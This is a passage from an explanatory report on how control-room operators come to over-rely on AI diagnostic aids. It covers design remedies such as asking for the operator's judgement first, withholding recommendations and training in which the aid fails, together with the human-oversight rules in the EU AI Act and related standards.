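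Explanations have worked better when people could test them. Heatmaps helped Siemens inspectors, who could compare the highlighted area with a faultless board, but helped radiologists much less. A control-room equivalent would show the readings that support a diagnosis beside any that contradict it. *Adjust for Trust* tested an aid that gave reasons for its advice when users' trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high. In experiments with lay people answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses, this reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38%. A control-room aid would have to estimate the operator's trust from moment to moment, which is hard to do without interrupting the work.

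### Asking for the operator's judgement first

When an aid identifies a fault immediately, the operator may never form their own diagnosis to compare with it. Software can prevent this by hiding its advice until the operator has entered a diagnosis or a set time has passed. The timed delay is weaker because the operator can spend it doing something else.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways of presenting AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an online experiment with 199 lay people who chose healthier ingredients for meals. Some participants answered before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A company that chooses software by asking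 operators what they like could therefore reject the version that prevents more errors. In *Adjust for Trust*, forced pauses when trust was high also reduced over-reliance.

Making their own judgment first doesn't prevent people from changing a right answer to a wrong one. The pathologists described earlier made their own estimates first and still gave up 38 correct ones. An operator who has committed to a wrong diagnosis may also defend it against good advice.

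Recording the person's first answer makes both errors measurable. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), which studies people who monitor drones for cyberattacks, uses two such measures. The first is how often people who start out wrong switch their answer when the AI is right. The second is how often people who start out right keep their answer when the AI is wrong. If operators start out right in 50 cases where the AI is wrong and keep their answer in 35, the second measure is 70%.

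These measures are more useful than comparing how often people accept advice with how often it is right. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* lists an acceptance rate above the system's accuracy as one possible sign of excessive reliance. But an operator could accept 90 of 100 recommendations from an aid that is right 90 times, matching its accuracy, while accepting all ten wrong ones and rejecting ten right ones.

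### When an extra check costs too much time

Asking for a first judgement costs little when a technician is deciding whether to replace a bearing next week. In an emergency, the delay can cause an error of its own. Suppose a plant's aid gives wrong advice 10% of the time and a check reveals 80% of its errors, after which the operator does the right thing. The check therefore reduces the chance of a wrong action from 10% to 2%. The operator also fails by acting too late, so the total probability of error is:

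1 − (1 − chance of a wrong action) × (1 − chance of acting too late)

The table uses invented chances of acting too late for two faults, one that gives the operator ten minutes and one that gives five.

| Time available | Too late without check | Too late with check | Total error without check | Total error with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1% | 2% | 10.9% | 4.0% |
| 5 minutes | 5% | 20% | 14.5% | 21.6% |

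The check prevents almost two-thirds of the errors when operators have ten minutes, but causes more errors than it prevents when they have five. As a rough rule, a check is worthwhile if it raises the chance of acting too late by less than the share of cases in which it would catch wrong advice. Here the limit is 8 percentage points, because the aid is wrong 10% of the time and the check catches 80% of those errors. If the aid were wrong only 1% of the time, the limit would be 0.8 points, and the check would not be worthwhile even with ten minutes available. This rule assumes that late and wrong actions are equally harmful. A plant should accept a higher risk of acting late if acting on a wrong diagnosis could cause an explosion but acting late would only shut the unit down.

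An operator can sometimes avoid the choice by taking a safe step that gives them more time. In the second formaldehyde scenario, slowing the pump kept the tank pressure up while the backup nitrogen supply started. An aid could recommend such a step immediately and prompt the operator to confirm the diagnosis before doing anything irreversible.

### Giving information in place of a recommendation

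A recommendation can lead operators to stop looking for alternatives, so some designers leave it out. Instead, the system shows the operator the state of the plant, the relevant evidence and perhaps the likely result of each option, and the operator chooses. *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes several versions of this approach, including one that helps people generate and test their own hypotheses and another that presents evidence for and against the AI's advice.

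If an operator suspects a leak, an aid of the first kind would list the readings that a leak explains, the readings it does not explain, and a further reading that could settle the question. It would not name the most likely fault. This design also keeps the operator in practice at diagnosis.

The clearest industrial evidence is still the icing experiment, in which wrong commands harmed pilots' performance more than wrong status displays did. Hints without recommendations also helped pilots prepare for diversions, though red highlights led some of them to avoid suitable airports. The benefit of withholding recommendations did not appear in a simulated process-control task. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) compared three aids that took over different amounts of fault management, and found complacency and automation bias with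 all three. Leaving the final choice to the operator may not help much if the aid has already supplied the diagnosis.

This remedy takes more time and requires more knowledge. A skilled operator may use the evidence well, but a novice may misdiagnose a fault that the aid would have named correctly. In the earlier formula, withholding the recommendation can lower the error rate with wrong advice, *e*₂, but raise the rate with right advice, *e*₁. Suppose *e*₁ rises from 5% to 10% and *e*₂ falls from 60% to 40%. If the aid is right 90% of the time, the overall error rate rises from 10.5% to 13%. If it is right 70% of the time, the rate falls from 21.5% to 19%. Withholding the recommendation therefore suits less reliable aids better, though it may also suit reliable ones if the errors from wrong advice are much more dangerous.

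### Training in which the aid fails

Operators who have seen only correct advice have no experience of the aid failing. Instructors can provide that experience in a simulator by making the aid miss a fault or name the wrong one, then showing the trainee which readings showed that the aid was wrong.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, compared two kinds of training for 24 people running a simulated process with a diagnostic aid. One group experienced faults that the aid failed to report, while the other was only told that failures might occur. The first group later monitored the process more carefully for missed alarms and made fewer omission errors. But the training had no effect on how carefully they checked the aid's diagnoses, or on how often they acted on wrong ones.

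The likely reason is that participants learned only that a fault can be present when the system reports none. They had not experienced a false diagnosis and kept trusting the diagnoses. The sample was also too small to rule out a modest effect on commission errors. An instructor who wants operators to question diagnoses should probably include wrong ones in the training, though this experiment did not test that.

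The wider evidence suggests that training is unlikely to be enough. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that practice alone does not overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. It found both problems in experts and novices. The conclusion about training may be too broad for omission errors, since Bahner and colleagues found that experience of misses reduced them.

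Trainers also have to avoid teaching operators to reject good advice. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, varied how long people used a fault-management aid before it failed, and whether that failure was their first or second. Failures influenced people more strongly than trouble-free use did. If the aid fails in one of every five training exercises but only once in 100 real cases, trainees could end up trusting it far too little. Trainers can tell them the real failure rate and include difficult faults that the aid diagnoses correctly. They may also need to repeat the exercises, because long periods of correct advice could weaken the effect of the training.

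### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which are those in listed uses or products. Providers must supply these systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them stay aware of the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias. This applies particularly to systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions. The people overseeing a system must also be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it.

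None of this applies to industrial systems yet. The EU postponed the dates in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will apply to the listed uses, which include critical infrastructure, from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a system already in use before the 2027 date is exempt unless its design changes significantly. Public authorities must make their existing systems comply by August 2030.

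The infrastructure category covers only AI safety components that help to manage or operate digital networks, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity. The system must also be for use by an organisation that a member state has designated as critical. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) exclude the oil sector and AI safety components in nuclear energy production, although AI in the electrical parts of a nuclear plant could be included. The category does not include chemical plants. Article 14 would therefore not apply to a refinery or the formaldehyde plant through this category, but it could apply to the control room of a gas supplier or electricity grid.

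A decision aid in a covered control room may still escape. The table gives four examples of software for electricity grids from the draft.

| What the software does | High-risk? | Commission's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Detects anomalies to support decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Yes | Supports decisions about critical functions |
| Warns the control centre of a coming outage | No | Only one precaution among several; a false warning causes no outage |
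| Detects anomalies for an operator to check | No | Adds to the operator's information but has no direct safety function |
| Forecasts imbalances between supply and demand | No | No direct link between the system and potential harm |

The reasoning about outage warnings covers only false alarms, not omission errors such as missing an outage because the software did not predict it. It is also unclear why the first system in the table is high-risk and the third is not, since both find anomalies and leave the decision to a person.

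The July amendment may change some of these answers. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) defines a safety component partly by its purpose, which must be to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Software used only for user assistance unrelated to safety does not qualify, but any system qualifies if its failure would endanger health and safety. An aid that recommends how to respond to a gas leak assists a user, but its purpose is plainly safety. The AI Act Service Desk's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) listed the Commission's guidelines as a draft, open for comment until 23 July.

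Machinery and aircraft are regulated differently. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) explains that the amendment moved machinery out of the group of products to which most of the high-risk rules apply directly. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the machinery rules. In aviation, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) requires the EU to take the Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 14, "into account" when it writes detailed rules for AI safety components. Article 14 will affect pilots and mechanics only through those later rules.

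Even where Article 14 applies, awareness is a weak protection. The pilots in Mosier and colleagues' engine-fire trials knew that the alert message alone did not prove a fire, but nearly all shut the engine down anyway. The Act also requires companies that supply or use AI to take measures to help their staff understand it, but the amended text does not require them to guarantee any particular level of understanding.

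### Do any rules require a test with wrong advice?

The AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems and consider foreseeable misuse, but it does not explicitly require them to give operators wrong advice and count how many follow it. A technical standard could add such a test, but by October 2026 only one of the Act's planned standards had appeared, and it concerns quality management.

Aviation guidance, including EASA's warnings about misplaced trust, identifies over-reliance as a problem but does not prescribe trials with wrong AI advice. EASA's certification standard for large aeroplanes, CS 25.1302, requires equipment to let crews manage the errors they can reasonably be expected to make with it. A manufacturer could show this by simulating failures of a decision aid, but the standard does not specify a trial with wrong AI advice.

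Nuclear guidance comes closest to a test standard for over-reliance. The 2012 edition of NUREG-0711, the NRC's guide for reviewing control rooms, calls for crews to test a new design in a simulator, in scenarios that include failures of instruments, automation and displays. Reviewers could reasonably treat a model's wrong diagnosis as one of those failures. But the guide predates current diagnostic models and sets no limit on how often crews may follow wrong advice. In 2024 the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators jointly published principles for developing AI systems, which cover human factors but do not set a test standard.

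Even a small test could be useful. Suppose 30 operators each face one wrong diagnosis among many right ones, and six act on it. The best estimate of *e*₂ for that fault is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 39%. This is imprecise, but without it a plant must invent a figure to judge how reliable its aid needs to be. Testing several kinds of wrong diagnosis would matter more than narrowing the interval for one, because some are much easier to spot than others.

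### The 2025 review of control-room aids

Little of the research has examined which designs, training and rules reduce over-reliance. Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta (2025), in *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms*, searched four databases and found 81 studies of how operators interact with decision aids, dating back to the late 1980s. They focused on the 43 published since 2015 and analysed 25 of these in depth.

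Of those 25 studies, 20 covered situation awareness, 12 covered trust and 7 covered explainability, meaning how well people can understand the reasons for a system's output. Only three studies covered all three topics, and two of those came from the formaldehyde-plant project. The nuclear and electricity sectors had four studies each, the chemical sector had two, and oil and gas had one.

Eighteen of the studies included an assessment, while seven only described a design. Mancuso and colleagues classed the assessment as user-centred in 11. The usual methods were questionnaires, interviews, eye-tracking and bodily signals such as heart rate. The review found that studies often mentioned trust but seldom measured it rigorously, and that developers often assessed explanations with technical tools or superficial user feedback.

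Mancuso and colleagues do not report how many studies counted errors or gave operators wrong advice. Their review is also a poor guide to how common such studies are, because they analysed in depth only studies that addressed situation awareness, trust or explainability. An experiment that only counted wrong diagnoses with and without an aid could have been excluded from that analysis. They found that more than half of the 25 studies lacked a user-centred assessment, and they call for operators to take part throughout development and for evaluations that follow operators over time.
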